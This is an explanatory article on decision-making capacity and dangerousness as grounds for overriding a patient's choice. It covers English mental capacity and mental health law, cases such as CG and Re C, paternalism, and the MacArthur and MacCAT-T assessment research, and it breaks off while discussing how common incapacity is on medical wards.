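# Decision-making capacity and dangerousness as grounds for overriding a patient's choice

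## Two grounds for overriding a patient's choice

An adult may normally refuse medical treatment, even when doctors think the refusal is foolish and even when it is likely to be fatal. This rule has two main exceptions in medicine and law. First, doctors may override a refusal if the patient lacks decision-making capacity ("capacity" for short), the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Second, many legal systems let the state hold people in hospital, and often treat them there, if a mental disorder makes them likely to seriously harm themselves or someone else. Lawyers call this involuntary commitment, and the ground for it is usually called dangerousness. Either ground can apply without the other.

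CG, a 59-year-old man diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia, repeatedly refused surgery for a large pituitary tumour. According to *Responding appropriately to the physical health needs* (2026), a case comment on the English legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, he refused because of a fixed belief that he had no tumour and that new glasses would cure his difficulties. Mrs Justice Theis found that this belief left him without the capacity to decide about the operation. She allowed the hospital to operate, using restraint before and after surgery if necessary.

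A different man, who also has a diagnosed mental disorder, might be able to explain what admission to a psychiatric ward would involve, what the medication would do for him and why he wants neither. He might also say calmly that he is going to attack his brother-in-law when he gets home. Nobody could say that he has got the central fact wrong, as Theis could of CG, so the hospital would need some other reason to keep him in.

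### Informed consent and the right to refuse

The right to refuse treatment comes from the doctrine of informed consent, which requires doctors to get a patient's informed and voluntary agreement before treating them. The doctrine is fairly recent. *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* (Appel, 2024) describes a medical culture before the 1960s in which doctors made the decisions and often did not tell patients what was wrong with them. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that nearly 90 percent of the American physicians he surveyed often or always kept a cancer diagnosis from the patient. By 1979 an identical survey found that nearly all of them disclosed it. Once patients had a say in their treatment, doctors needed a way to tell which patients were able to decide, and the modern idea of capacity dates from those years.

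The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* sets out the four-item checklist that many clinicians learn for informed consent. The patient must have capacity, the clinician must disclose the relevant information, the patient must understand it, and the patient must choose voluntarily. The first and third items can be confused because capacity includes the ability to understand the information, while the third item requires that the patient did understand it. Capacity also includes the abilities to appreciate that the facts apply to oneself, to reason about the options and to express a choice.

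Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs these decisions in England and Wales, a person is presumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise, so patients don't have to prove their capacity before refusing treatment. Many other Western jurisdictions presume the same. The Act also rules out treating people as incapable before taking "all practicable steps" to help them decide, or "merely because" their decision is unwise. A strange decision can be a reason to look into someone's capacity, but it doesn't prove that they lack it. Wheeler writes in *Articulating best interests*, a note for hospital staff, that doctors can try to change the mind of a patient who has capacity, but the patient "has the last word", and what would be best for the patient never comes up as a legal question.

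In September 2026, the Court of Appeal held that the presumption of capacity does not allow a council to ignore reasons to doubt a person's capacity. When there is such a reason, a qualified professional must assess capacity before the council finishes assessing the person's needs. In the case, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) describes, a London council had assessed a man's need for social care without assessing his capacity, and the first judge had held that the presumption entitled it to do so. The ruling is about social care, but the commentary takes its reasoning to apply wherever professionals do work in which a person's capacity might matter. That seems right, because a presumption decides what happens when there is no evidence either way and does not excuse a failure to collect evidence.

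### How the two grounds differ

Capacity concerns whether the patient's own decision should govern. If it should, the fact that the decision will turn out badly is not in itself a reason to override it, though philosophers disagree about whether a riskier choice requires more capacity. Dangerousness concerns whether the state may act regardless of what the patient decides.

The English statute on detention makes the contrast plain. Under section 3 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* (1983), a hospital may detain someone for treatment if four things are true:

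- the person has a mental disorder of a nature or degree that makes hospital treatment appropriate
- the treatment is necessary for the person's health or safety, or to protect other people
- the person cannot get the treatment without detention
- appropriate treatment is available.

None of the four conditions concerns decision-making capacity, so the man who threatened his brother-in-law could pass every test of understanding and reasoning and still meet all four.

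"Dangerousness" is a slightly misleading label for this test, since a threat to the patient's own health is enough to meet it. The *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025) will narrow the test by requiring that "serious harm may be caused" to the patient or another person, and doctors will have to weigh the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm. The new wording doesn't mention capacity either. The new grounds are not yet in force. Camden Council, in guidance for its social care staff, expects no substantial changes before 2027, and Dalley, Woods and Crackett, in *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*, expect the whole reform to take ten years.

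The table compares the two grounds in England and Wales, where each has its own statute. The details on detention come from Oxford Health's *Section 3*, an NHS trust's page for patients, and Cumberland Council's *Understanding the Mental Health Act 1983*. The details on capacity disputes come from East Sussex County Council's *Factsheet*.

| | Lack of capacity | Dangerousness |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The professional proposing the treatment; the Court of Protection in disputed cases | Two doctors and an approved mental health professional |
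| What they must show | The person cannot make this decision now, even with help | Mental disorder, plus a need for detention to protect the person's health or safety or other people |
| What they may then do | Whatever is in the person's best interests, by the least restrictive route | Detain the person and treat the mental disorder, if necessary without consent |
| How long it lasts | No fixed term; it covers the decision in hand | Up to 28 days for assessment; up to six months for treatment, renewable for six months and then a year at a time |
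| Who reviews it | Informal meetings, then complaints bodies, then the Court of Protection | A tribunal, if the patient appeals; a second-opinion doctor after three months of medication without consent |

Detained patients have the more formal protection. In debates collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 26 contributions to the Mental Health Act 2025 (Ministerial Extracts Only)*, ministers listed these patients' existing rights to a tribunal appeal, an advocate and, in certain circumstances, a second medical opinion. A confused patient on a surgical ward has no timetable for such checks, and a mistake about their capacity may go uncorrected until a relative or nurse objects.

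The gap probably widened in 2026. In a case known as *AGNI*, the UK Supreme Court changed the approach to deciding when someone is "deprived of liberty" under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles them to legal safeguards. A patient who is in hospital for treatment is ordinarily not deprived of liberty just because staff would stop them from leaving while medication had left them confused. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) covers the first detailed application of the ruling to medical treatment. It concerned AB, a pregnant 17-year-old with a severe learning disability, whose doctors planned to sedate her briefly before a caesarean so that the unfamiliar surroundings would not distress her. The judge thought that, by contrast, a patient who was sedated despite strongly objecting to the operation and wanting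 a vaginal birth might well be deprived of her liberty. So both the purpose of a restriction and the patient's objection to it now matter.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interference with people for their own good, and philosophers classify it by whether the choice interfered with is really the person's own. Soft paternalists think interference is justified only when the person is not acting knowledgeably and voluntarily enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism adds that they also allow interference when it is necessary to find out whether the person is doing so. Hard paternalists would sometimes interfere even with a fully informed and voluntary choice.

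Joel Feinberg, the American legal philosopher who did most to develop the distinction, accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, in his view, the law always has a good reason to prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is "less than substantially voluntary". He held that the harm people do to themselves through voluntary conduct is never a good reason for a criminal ban. He based this on personal sovereignty, the idea that people rule over their own lives much as a state rules over its territory.

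This idea predates Feinberg. John Stuart Mill otherwise opposed compelling adults for their own good, but The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* recounts that he allowed forcibly stopping a person from crossing an unsafe bridge. Mill reasoned that a person who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him doesn't go against anything he has chosen.

CG's case is similar. He wanted new glasses because he thought they would cure his difficulties, so presumably he wanted to be cured. His refusal was based on a mistake about what would cure him, and his illness prevented him from correcting it. Overriding his refusal is soft paternalism, which even people who care a great deal about autonomy can accept if the finding of incapacity is correct. This is why incapacity is the less controversial of the two grounds.

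Feinberg also thought the state may act "when temporary intervention is necessary" to find out whether a person's choice is voluntary (quoted in Arneson, 1980, *Mill versus Paternalism*). Emergency holding powers are somewhat similar. In England, a person in a mental health crisis can spend up to 24 hours in a "place of safety" while professionals assess them, or 36 if the professionals cannot finish in time, according to the NHS's *Mental Health Act* page. But the professionals are considering whether the person needs care or detention, not only whether their choice was voluntary.

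Overriding a patient's choice because he is dangerous to other people is justified by their protection, not by paternalism. Mill held that society may use power over someone against their will only "to prevent harm to others", a passage from which Dworkin starts his own discussion in *Paternalism*. The hospital that detains the man in the second example does it to protect the brother-in-law, so the man can't object that he is lucid, any more than he could if he had already thrown a punch. But Mill's principle applies to everybody, and states do not usually lock up people without a mental disorder because of what they might do next. Protecting third parties explains why the state has an interest in the man, but it takes a further argument to show why his diagnosis should expose him to preventive detention when an equally threatening neighbour without one would go home.

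Danger to oneself does not fit neatly under either ground. Detaining a suicidal patient is soft paternalism if the patient lacks capacity and hard paternalism if the patient has it, but the 1983 Act uses the same wording for both cases.

### One decision at one time

CG lacked capacity to decide about his surgery, but he may still have had capacity to decide where to live or how to spend his money. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who cannot handle complex financial issues but can decide what to buy at the local shop. Capacity also varies over time. A patient who is delirious with an infection on Monday may be able to decide by Thursday, and if the operation can wait, the duty to help people decide for themselves is a reason to delay it. Small changes can help too. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* mention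 putting people somewhere they feel comfortable or bringing in an expert to help them express their views.

Until the 1970s, Appel writes, courts usually decided whether a person had decision-making capacity. A person found "incompetent" was considered so for all purposes, a guardian took over every decision, and only a court could reverse the finding. Doctors now make most findings about capacity for medical decisions. They assess each decision separately and can reverse a finding fairly easily.

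Some of the confusion between "capacity" and "competence" goes back to this change. Appel would keep "competence" for the judgments of courts and "capacity" for the assessments of doctors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same convention but questions whether it holds in practice. A doctor's assessment has legal force unless someone challenges it, and judges now often rule only on the single decision at issue. Usage also varies by country. In Britain "capacity" is usually the legal term, while in the United States "competence" has the legal connotations. For medical decisions the two terms are nearly interchangeable, and much of the older literature on "competence to consent" is about what most people would now call capacity.

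### After a finding of incapacity

In many places, when a patient cannot make a decision, a surrogate, usually a family member, makes it for them. The surrogate tries to choose as the patient would have chosen, or in the patient's best interests if nobody knows what the patient would have chosen. English law puts best interests first, but treats the patient's wishes, feelings and values as part of them. Relatives in England have no automatic power to decide. The patient may have appointed an attorney in advance, or the court may appoint a deputy. Otherwise the clinicians decide after consulting the people close to the patient. If the patient has no family or friends, an independent advocate must take part in decisions about serious treatment.

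The scope of this duty is unsettled. In *Townsend*, a 2026 case about a hospital that had decided to stop offering a man dialysis, the Court of Appeal held that every decision about an incapacitated adult's treatment must be in the patient's best interests, with no exception for "clinical" decisions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* explains that, as a result, if the family and doctors agree that life-sustaining treatment should end, they can end it without going to court. If they can't resolve a disagreement, the case must go to the Court of Protection, although the court cannot make doctors give a treatment that they think clinically inappropriate. According to the commentary, this is hard to reconcile with an earlier Supreme Court decision, under which people without capacity should get no less than other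 patients but cannot demand more. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) noted in July that the case had permission to appeal.

A finding of incapacity gives someone else the final say, but the patient's wishes still matter. The judge in AB's case would not write that AB's wishes were unknown, because readers might conclude that AB was incapable of having any. AB expressed preferences by reacting to what was happening, and had so far raised no objection. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease can no longer follow the facts well enough to decide about treatment, yet still care about things and hold values. Where their present values conflict with instructions they wrote years earlier, she would give the present values more weight than the usual rule does, and have carers help them pursue those values.

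Force also has drawbacks that count in the decision. Treatment may fail if the patient won't cooperate, and a patient with a chronic mental illness who loses trust in doctors may stay away the next time. But not intervening can do serious damage. The commentary on CG's case describes a series of earlier cases in which clinicians "froze" when a patient with a mental illness refused care for a physical disease, and the patient came to serious harm or died. Theis answered that CG should be "in no worse position due to his lack of capacity" than anyone else who needed the operation.

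## Testing the four abilities

Clinicians assess capacity mainly by talking to the patient. They explain the decision, ask questions, and judge from the answers whether the patient has the four abilities that make up capacity: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Most American hospitals now use this list. Fifty years ago doctors and courts used several different tests, some of which made it very easy to overrule a patient who disagreed with the doctor.

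### How the criteria developed

In 1977, *Tests of competency to consent to treatment*, by the psychiatrist Loren Roth, the lawyer Alan Meisel and the sociologist Charles Lidz, listed five tests then in use. An assessor could ask whether the patient had made a choice, whether its outcome would be "reasonable", whether the patient's reasons were "rational", whether the patient was able to understand the risks and benefits, or whether the patient actually understood them. They did not recommend one test over the others, and Appel quotes their remark that looking for a single test is "a search for a Holy Grail".

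The reasonable-outcome test has largely disappeared. Doctors think the treatments they recommend are reasonable, so the test lets them treat almost any refusal as a sign of incapacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they once often did. In 1982 a commission of ethicists set up by the US Congress rejected the test, though it thought a few people's goals might be "so idiosyncratic" as to raise questions about their capacity.

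In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso drew the four abilities from the legal standards: communicating a choice, understanding relevant information, appreciating the situation and its consequences, and manipulating information rationally. None of the four concerns the outcome of the choice. In *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007), Appelbaum matched each ability with questions that a doctor can ask at the bedside. According to Appelbaum, patients must understand the alternatives to the proposed treatment, including no treatment, and be able to compare them.

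### Before the questions

Because the law presumes capacity, an assessor needs a reason to doubt it. The patient may seem confused, hold a delusion that bears on the decision, or be unable to say why they are in hospital. A psychiatric diagnosis or a refusal is not enough by itself.

Clinicians usually assess capacity because a patient has refused treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, note that about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refuse treatment, while far more have trouble making decisions. In their sample, between a quarter and a half of the patients with schizophrenia showed substantial impairment, depending on how many abilities were counted. A hospital that assesses only patients who refuse will miss most of those who consent without understanding what they have agreed to.

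However, an assessment can do harm. Appel and his fellow psychiatrist Omar Mirza describe it as a "capacity challenge" to the patient's right to decide, often made by a psychiatrist the patient has never met. They advise against assessing capacity when the result would change nothing, for example because the surgeon would not operate on an unwilling patient anyway. Appel also cites a study by William Garrett and colleagues, which found that doctors at a large New York hospital requested far more unnecessary capacity consultations for Black and Hispanic patients than for white and Asian patients.

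The next step is to look for causes of incapacity that staff can fix. In *Re T*, a 1992 English case about a refused blood transfusion, the Court of Appeal said that confusion, shock, fatigue, pain and drugs can temporarily remove capacity. Staff should treat any infection or pain, find a missing hearing aid, and see a drowsy patient between doses of medication. The 1988 paper says that patients should have a chance to show "their highest level of mental functioning". Some reformers would like this kind of support to replace capacity tests altogether. Doctors also must not use a later loss of capacity to override a refusal. In Appel's example, a patient with capacity refuses emergency dialysis. The doctors may not wait until kidney failure makes the patient confused and then start dialysis on the ground that the patient no longer has capacity.

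Staff then have to explain the decision properly. *Clinical Issues in the Assessment of Competency* lists inaccurate or incomplete disclosure among the factors that lead to wrong assessments, since patients can't understand what they haven't been told. How staff explain the decision matters too. Grisso and Appelbaum's researchers described an illness and its treatment to patients with schizophrenia all at once, then asked them to repeat it in their own words. The patients scored 4.7 out of 10 on average. When the researchers presented the same material again, one paragraph at a time, the average rose to 6.2. The healthy comparison group also improved, from 6.1 to 8.4. Because the second presentation was both a repetition and simpler, the figures don't show which of the two helped. Either way, staff should explain the decision again to a patient who fails after one explanation.

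### Questioning the patient

**Expressing a choice.** The patient must be able to reach a decision, communicate it and keep to it long enough for staff to act on it. Appelbaum suggests asking whether the patient has decided and what the decision is. MDedge, a medical news site, advises that blinking or writing is as good as speaking. A patient fails if they have no way to signal a choice or if they switch between yes and no every few minutes, but not if they change their mind after hearing something new.

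**Understanding.** The assessor asks patients to describe, in their own words, what is wrong, what the doctor proposes, what good and harm it might do, and what the alternatives are. This matters because a patient can repeat a doctor's phrase without knowing what it means. For example, a patient does not understand a proposed foot amputation if, after a second explanation, they still cannot say that it would remove their foot. But patients don't need to know how an anaesthetic works, because a standard that high would disqualify most healthy people.

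To test **appreciation**, the assessor asks what the patient believes about their own case, with questions such as "What do you think is wrong with your health now?" and "Do you think this treatment could help you?" The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who could report that her surgeons wanted to amputate and that they thought she might die otherwise, yet talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She knew what the surgeons thought but apparently did not believe it. Appel imagines a patient who agrees that antibiotics cure pneumonia but thinks he doesn't need them because a magical force field protects him. The assessor would discover this only by asking about his own pneumonia. By contrast, a Christian Scientist who expects prayer to heal her, whatever the doctors say, does not fail just because the doctors disagree.

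**Reasoning.** The assessor asks how the patient arrived at the choice and why it is better than the alternatives. A patient might fail by saying that staying alive matters most to them, agreeing that only surgery can keep them alive, and then refusing surgery without being able to connect the refusal to anything they care about. An unpopular conclusion is not a failure of reasoning. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood because God forbids it has reasoned well from their beliefs, and so has a dialysis patient who would rather die than continue dialysis.

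Assessors can also mistake difficulty explaining a choice for bad reasoning. Appel objects that the four-abilities test penalises patients who know what they want but cannot explain it. He cites the legal scholar Eilionóir Flynn, who argues from psychological research that people often think up their reasons when someone asks for them. This is a good objection to requiring a fluent defence of a refusal, but it is less persuasive against asking for reasons at all, because a patient's reasons are often the only way to discover a delusion.

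### Judging and recording

Each ability comes in degrees, but an assessor must decide whether or not the patient has capacity, because somebody must have the final say. A serious deficit in any one ability can be enough to find that the patient lacks it. Assessors have to judge how serious the deficit must be, and many guidelines make that threshold depend on what is at stake.

A good record states the decision, the date, what staff told the patient, what help they tried, what the patient replied and why the assessor reached the conclusion. The next doctor cannot check a record that says only "lacks capacity". The details matter most when the impairment is hard to see. Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986), in *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence*, warn that incapacity in depression, mania, paranoia or anorexia can be subtle enough to deceive both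 the assessor and the court.

### The English test

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses a slightly different list. People are unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. Failing at any one of these is enough. They need to retain the information only long enough to decide, so a patient with dementia who has forgotten the conversation by evening may still have had capacity in the morning.

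Appreciation is not on the list. Some researchers count it as part of "use", arguing that people can't use information they don't accept, and treat "weigh" as reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that there is no consensus that the two tests are equivalent, but they would often give the same result. For example, CG did not believe he had a tumour, so he could hardly weigh the danger of leaving it in his head.

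The Act also requires that the inability result from an impairment or disturbance of the person's mind or brain. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, describes the patient in *Re T* as a woman of apparently normal intelligence, without mental illness, who refused a transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The court held that the mother's influence made the refusal ineffective. Under the 2005 Act, pressure from a relative would not by itself amount to incapacity, however badly it distorted the decision, so a court would need another legal ground for intervening.

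### Measuring the abilities

Grisso and Appelbaum wanted to know how often psychiatric patients lack these abilities. In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, they tested recently admitted hospital patients in three American cities: 75 with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with a healthy person from the same community who was of the same sex and race and similar in age, education and occupation.

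The researchers used three instruments. To test understanding, they described a disorder and its treatments and asked participants to explain them back. To test appreciation, they asked patients how far they agreed with statements about their own illness and whether treatment might help. To test reasoning, they gave participants a story about someone choosing between treatments, asked what that person should do and why, and set short problems in logic and probability. The table gives the percentage of each group that scored in the impaired range.

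| | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Healthy comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 28 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 24 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Appreciation | 23 | 12 | 2 | not tested |
| At least one of these | 52 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on any given measure, which is strong evidence against assuming that people in psychiatric hospitals can't make decisions about treatment. But about half of the patients with schizophrenia were impaired on at least one measure. The poorest understanding scores came mostly from patients with disorganised thinking, so a patient's current symptoms are a better warning sign than the diagnosis.

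For understanding and reasoning, Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for "impaired" so that fewer than 5 percent of any healthy group would fall below them. They expected courts to find many of the low scorers capable, so "impaired" here does not mean legally incapable. The figures probably understate how common serious impairment is, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study.

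The measures picked out different people. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which uses the same sample, reports that some patients who passed the hardest of the three standards failed an easier one. A state that requires only understanding will therefore find different patients incapable than a state that also requires appreciation.

These instruments were too long for everyday use, and they tested patients on standard information instead of their own treatment. Grisso, Appelbaum and Carolyn Hill-Fotouhi designed a shorter interview for clinicians, introduced it in *The MacCAT-T* (1997), and tried it out on 40 recently hospitalised patients. It takes about 20 minutes, according to MDedge. The clinician explains the patient's disorder, asks the patient to describe it, explains again anything they missed, and asks whether they have any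 reason to doubt that they have it. The clinician then does much the same for the proposed treatment and its risks. Finally, the patient chooses an option, explains the choice, and says how it might affect their everyday life.

The clinician scores each part of the interview 0, 1 or 2. The maximum is 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. There is no overall score or pass mark, which is sensible because high marks for understanding can't make up for a delusion about the diagnosis. The clinician therefore uses the interview to organise the evidence, then decides whether the patient has capacity.

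### The man who would not lose his foot

The English case *Re C* shows how the steps work together. C was 68 and had spent about thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, with chronic paranoid schizophrenia. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon thought he would die very soon without an amputation below the knee, and put his chances of survival with other treatment at 15 percent at most. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". *The Right to Choose* recounts that he agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, which worked. He went to court when the hospital refused to promise that it would never amputate.

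There was good reason to assess C, because he was refusing an operation that might save his life and he had delusions. One, according to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no*, was that he was "a great doctor". By the time Mr Justice Thorpe heard the case at the hospital, the smaller operation and antibiotics had improved C's condition, so nobody had to question him during an emergency, when an infection might have been clouding his mind.

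The failure of disclosure affected C's psychiatrist, who was sure that he lacked capacity but had not heard that the smaller operation had reduced the immediate danger. Thorpe thought that her belief that C would soon die had influenced her view of his ability to decide. She may have been unintentionally applying the old reasonable-outcome test.

According to The Independent's *Law Report*, Thorpe divided decision-making into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. C could take in and retain what the doctors told him. His choice was clear, and he kept to it when several people tried to change his mind. His reasoning was at least consistent, since he cooperated with every treatment except amputation, which carried a 15 percent risk of death.

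Whether C believed the information was much harder to assess. The outside psychiatrist, who supported C's right to refuse, thought that C did not really believe he might soon die. The psychiatrist could not tell whether this was because of the schizophrenia, ordinary conviction or both. Nothing suggested that C's delusions of persecution extended to the doctors treating his foot. Thorpe found that C believed the information "in his own way", and that the hospital's side had not shown that his understanding of the treatment was insufficient. He ordered the hospital not to amputate, then or later, without C's written consent.

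The result seems right, although "in his own way" is a generous phrase and a strict assessor could have failed C on appreciation. The law presumed that C had capacity, and the expert whom the judge trusted could not say that illness caused C's disbelief. Parliament later dropped belief as a separate stage in the 2005 Act, so a court today would have to consider C's doubts under understanding or weighing.

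Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) describes a similar 2015 case with the opposite finding on capacity. Mr B, a 73-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia and a severely infected leg, heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. The court found that his illness deprived him of capacity to decide about amputation, but the judge refused to authorise the operation because he concluded that forcing it on Mr B was not in his best interests.

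### Whose beliefs count as false?

Appreciation is the most controversial of the four abilities. An assessor tests understanding by comparing the patient's answer with what the doctor said, but to test appreciation, the assessor has to decide whether the doctor was right and whether the patient has an acceptable reason for thinking otherwise.

Appel argues that requiring appreciation already forces hospitals to make exceptions. Christian Scientists doubt that modern medicine works, which looks like a failure of appreciation, yet hospitals generally let them refuse it. An old woman with advanced cancer may insist her pain is only rheumatism, and few doctors would force chemotherapy on her for a small chance of longer life. Appel compares the growing list of exceptions to the extra circles Ptolemy added to preserve his model of the planets orbiting the earth.

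Defenders of appreciation reply that the origin of the belief is what matters, and that a belief learned from a church or family differs from one that appeared with a psychosis. The MacArthur researchers also tried to separate reasonable doubt from fixed delusion. When patients said that treatment would not help, the researchers asked a hypothetical question that removed the stated reason. For example, if a man said that no pill had ever worked for him, an interviewer might ask whether he would consider a new pill that had helped most people in his position. Only patients who held rigidly to the belief got low scores.

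These precautions help, but they don't make appreciation value-free. A strange belief about healing gets more respect if 400,000 people share it than if one man holds it, and that difference partly reflects tolerance rather than anyone's mental abilities. Dropping appreciation would be worse, though, because CG would then have had the right to refuse surgery for a tumour he did not believe he had. It makes more sense to keep the requirement narrow, so that a belief counts against capacity only if it is about a matter of fact, it survives a serious attempt to talk it through, and the refusal depends on it. Assessors seem able to recognise such beliefs fairly consistently. The University of Western Ontario's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* reports a small reliability test in which trained raters agreed closely about appreciation, though less closely than about the other abilities.

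### Anorexia and depression

A narrow appreciation test won't identify patients who have the facts right but whose priorities seem to come from their illness. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young women with anorexia and tested them with the MacCAT-T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the women did about as well on the test as healthy people. Yet they said in the interviews that being thin mattered more than family, friends, education or even life. One said that she "didn't mind dying" but "really didn't want to", and that losing weight was "the main thing".

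Tan and her colleagues called these "pathological values" and suggested that they could undermine capacity because the disorder caused them. This would explain why a Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood while a woman with anorexia perhaps may not refuse food. But the proposal has three problems. A value can come from an illness without making anyone worse at deciding. If having these values is enough to remove capacity, everybody with anorexia lacks capacity to refuse treatment, and doctors are again judging capacity by diagnosis. And psychiatrists define anorexia partly by the desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire doesn't explain much.

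Hope and his colleagues later offered a different account. They think that a patient may know she is dangerously thin and still feel fat, much as a stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. When she has to decide about food, she acts on the feeling. If a doctor asks for her reasons, she may say that she would rather risk death than gain weight, because only that answer makes her refusal sound logical. She may not have held this preference before the doctor asked. This account seems more promising than pathological values because it identifies something wrong with how she makes the decision. However, nobody yet has a reliable way to tell such a patient from one who really prefers the risk.

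Depression raises the same problem in a milder form. In the MacArthur study, the depressed patients who saw no value in treatment most often said that they were "too sick" for anything to help. An assessor can test that prediction, which is often mistaken, under appreciation. It is much harder to fault a patient who agrees that treatment would probably work but doesn't care. Studies that find depressed people capable may not resolve this problem. In *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research*, nearly all of the 26 depressed women did well, and those with worse symptoms did no worse. But they were outpatients deciding about research, and the interview could not measure whether they cared what happened to them.

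The psychiatrist Scott Kim would let assessors consider whether the values behind a decision are the patient's own. He would ask whether the patient is acting out of character, and whether the change began with the illness. A man who stopped taking his antidepressants three weeks ago and soon afterwards wanted to die would be a clear example. The test is less useful for anorexia, because the illness often begins before a girl has settled adult values to compare with, and because some patients regard it as part of who they are. People can also change their minds because of what being ill has taught them. Kim therefore wants assessors to use the test very cautiously, and would not let failing it alone decide whether a patient has capacity.

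Charles Culver and Bernard Gert go further and would override a severely depressed patient's refusal of electroconvulsive therapy. The treatment has helped her before, but it terrifies her and she would rather die than have it again. She understands everything, and her choice fits her fears. Their reason is that most reasonable people would judge the choice irrational. Their conclusion is easy to sympathise with in this case, but most reasonable people might say the same of the dialysis patient who wants to stop treatment, and protecting unpopular choices like his was the reason for giving up the reasonable-outcome test.

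### Refusing without comparing the options

Other critics think the standard test denies capacity to too many people. *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions* (Navin, Brummett and Wasserman, 2021) describes Mrs P, a 77-year-old woman with dementia and kidney disease who had stopped eating and taking her medication. She said she wanted no more procedures or tubes and just wanted to go home. She could not say what the catheter in her chest was for, so her doctors found she lacked capacity. Her daughter agreed to dialysis and a feeding tube. Staff had to sedate and restrain Mrs P to provide them, and she pulled out the feeding tube.

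Navin and colleagues accept that Mrs P could not compare her options, but argue that she might not have needed to. A patient can make a burdens-based refusal if every treatment on offer involves something she objects to so strongly that no foreseeable benefit would make up for it. She can make a goals-based refusal if treatment conflicts with a goal she puts above everything else, such as dying naturally. They think her refusal in either case should have the same authority as anybody else's.

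They point out that people make decisions like this all the time. Someone who can't bear the thought of moving house doesn't need to view the flats for sale before deciding to stay, nor does a committed celibate need to learn about each possible partner.

They do require that the patient give the same reason consistently, that nobody is coercing her, that her refusal doesn't result from delusion or mental illness, and that she understands in a general way how serious the consequences could be. Because she has already shown trouble understanding the facts, her doctors should also look for evidence that the objection is overriding. This may come from her explanation now, an explanation she gave years ago, or the way she has lived. A child who hates needles would not normally qualify, because the child probably doesn't understand how serious the consequences of refusing every injection could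 be.

C fits this description well, since he objected to losing his foot but accepted everything else. CG does not, because his refusal depended on a delusion.

Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, sympathise with the worry but think the proposal changes less than it appears. Navin and colleagues still require the same four abilities and still reach a yes-or-no answer. Only the kind and amount of understanding, appreciation and reasoning differ. That is true, but it may be an advantage, because a hospital could adopt the proposal and keep its existing test. An assessor would only have to ask what a person needs to understand to refuse all tubes, which is much less than they need to understand to choose between two.

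The word "overriding" raises a more serious difficulty. Mrs P can put avoiding tubes above staying alive only if she realises that she is choosing between them. If she can't keep in mind that she will probably die without dialysis, "no more tubes" may express how miserable she is today rather than a settled view about how she wants her life to end. The condition that she must grasp the consequences in a general way is meant to deal with this, but whether it does depends on how demanding it is. The condition about mental illness also brings back the argument over anorexia. Many patients with anorexia have long pursued an overriding goal, and Navin and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether such preferences belong to the patient's true self.

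Doctors could sometimes reach the same result without finding that the patient has capacity. Mr B lacked capacity, and he kept his leg only because a judge decided that amputation was not in his best interests. If Mrs P's refusal met the conditions, her doctors would have to respect it even if they and her daughter were convinced dialysis was best for her. Before accepting her refusal, they would need to talk to her on several different days, preferably when she was not sedated or tied down, and ask her daughter what her mother used to say about dying in hospital.

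## How reliable capacity assessments are

At least a quarter of patients on general hospital wards can't make decisions about their own treatment, and doctors fail to recognize this in more than half of them. Trained assessors who use the same structured interview usually agree about which patients lack capacity. Doctors who rely on their impressions agree much less often, and even specialists can disagree badly about people with mild dementia.

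### How common incapacity is

A 2004 study covered 302 consecutive patients admitted to acute medical wards. The researchers counted 72 as lacking capacity without an interview, because these patients were unconscious, severely cognitively impaired or unable to express a choice. Another 71 refused to take part or could not speak English. The researchers interviewed the other 159 using the MacCAT-T and judged that 50 lacked capacity. Together, the 72 and the 50 make up 40 percent of all the patients, and the true figure is probably higher, since some of the 71 presumably lacked capacity too. The patients' clinical teams had recognised only 12 of the 50.

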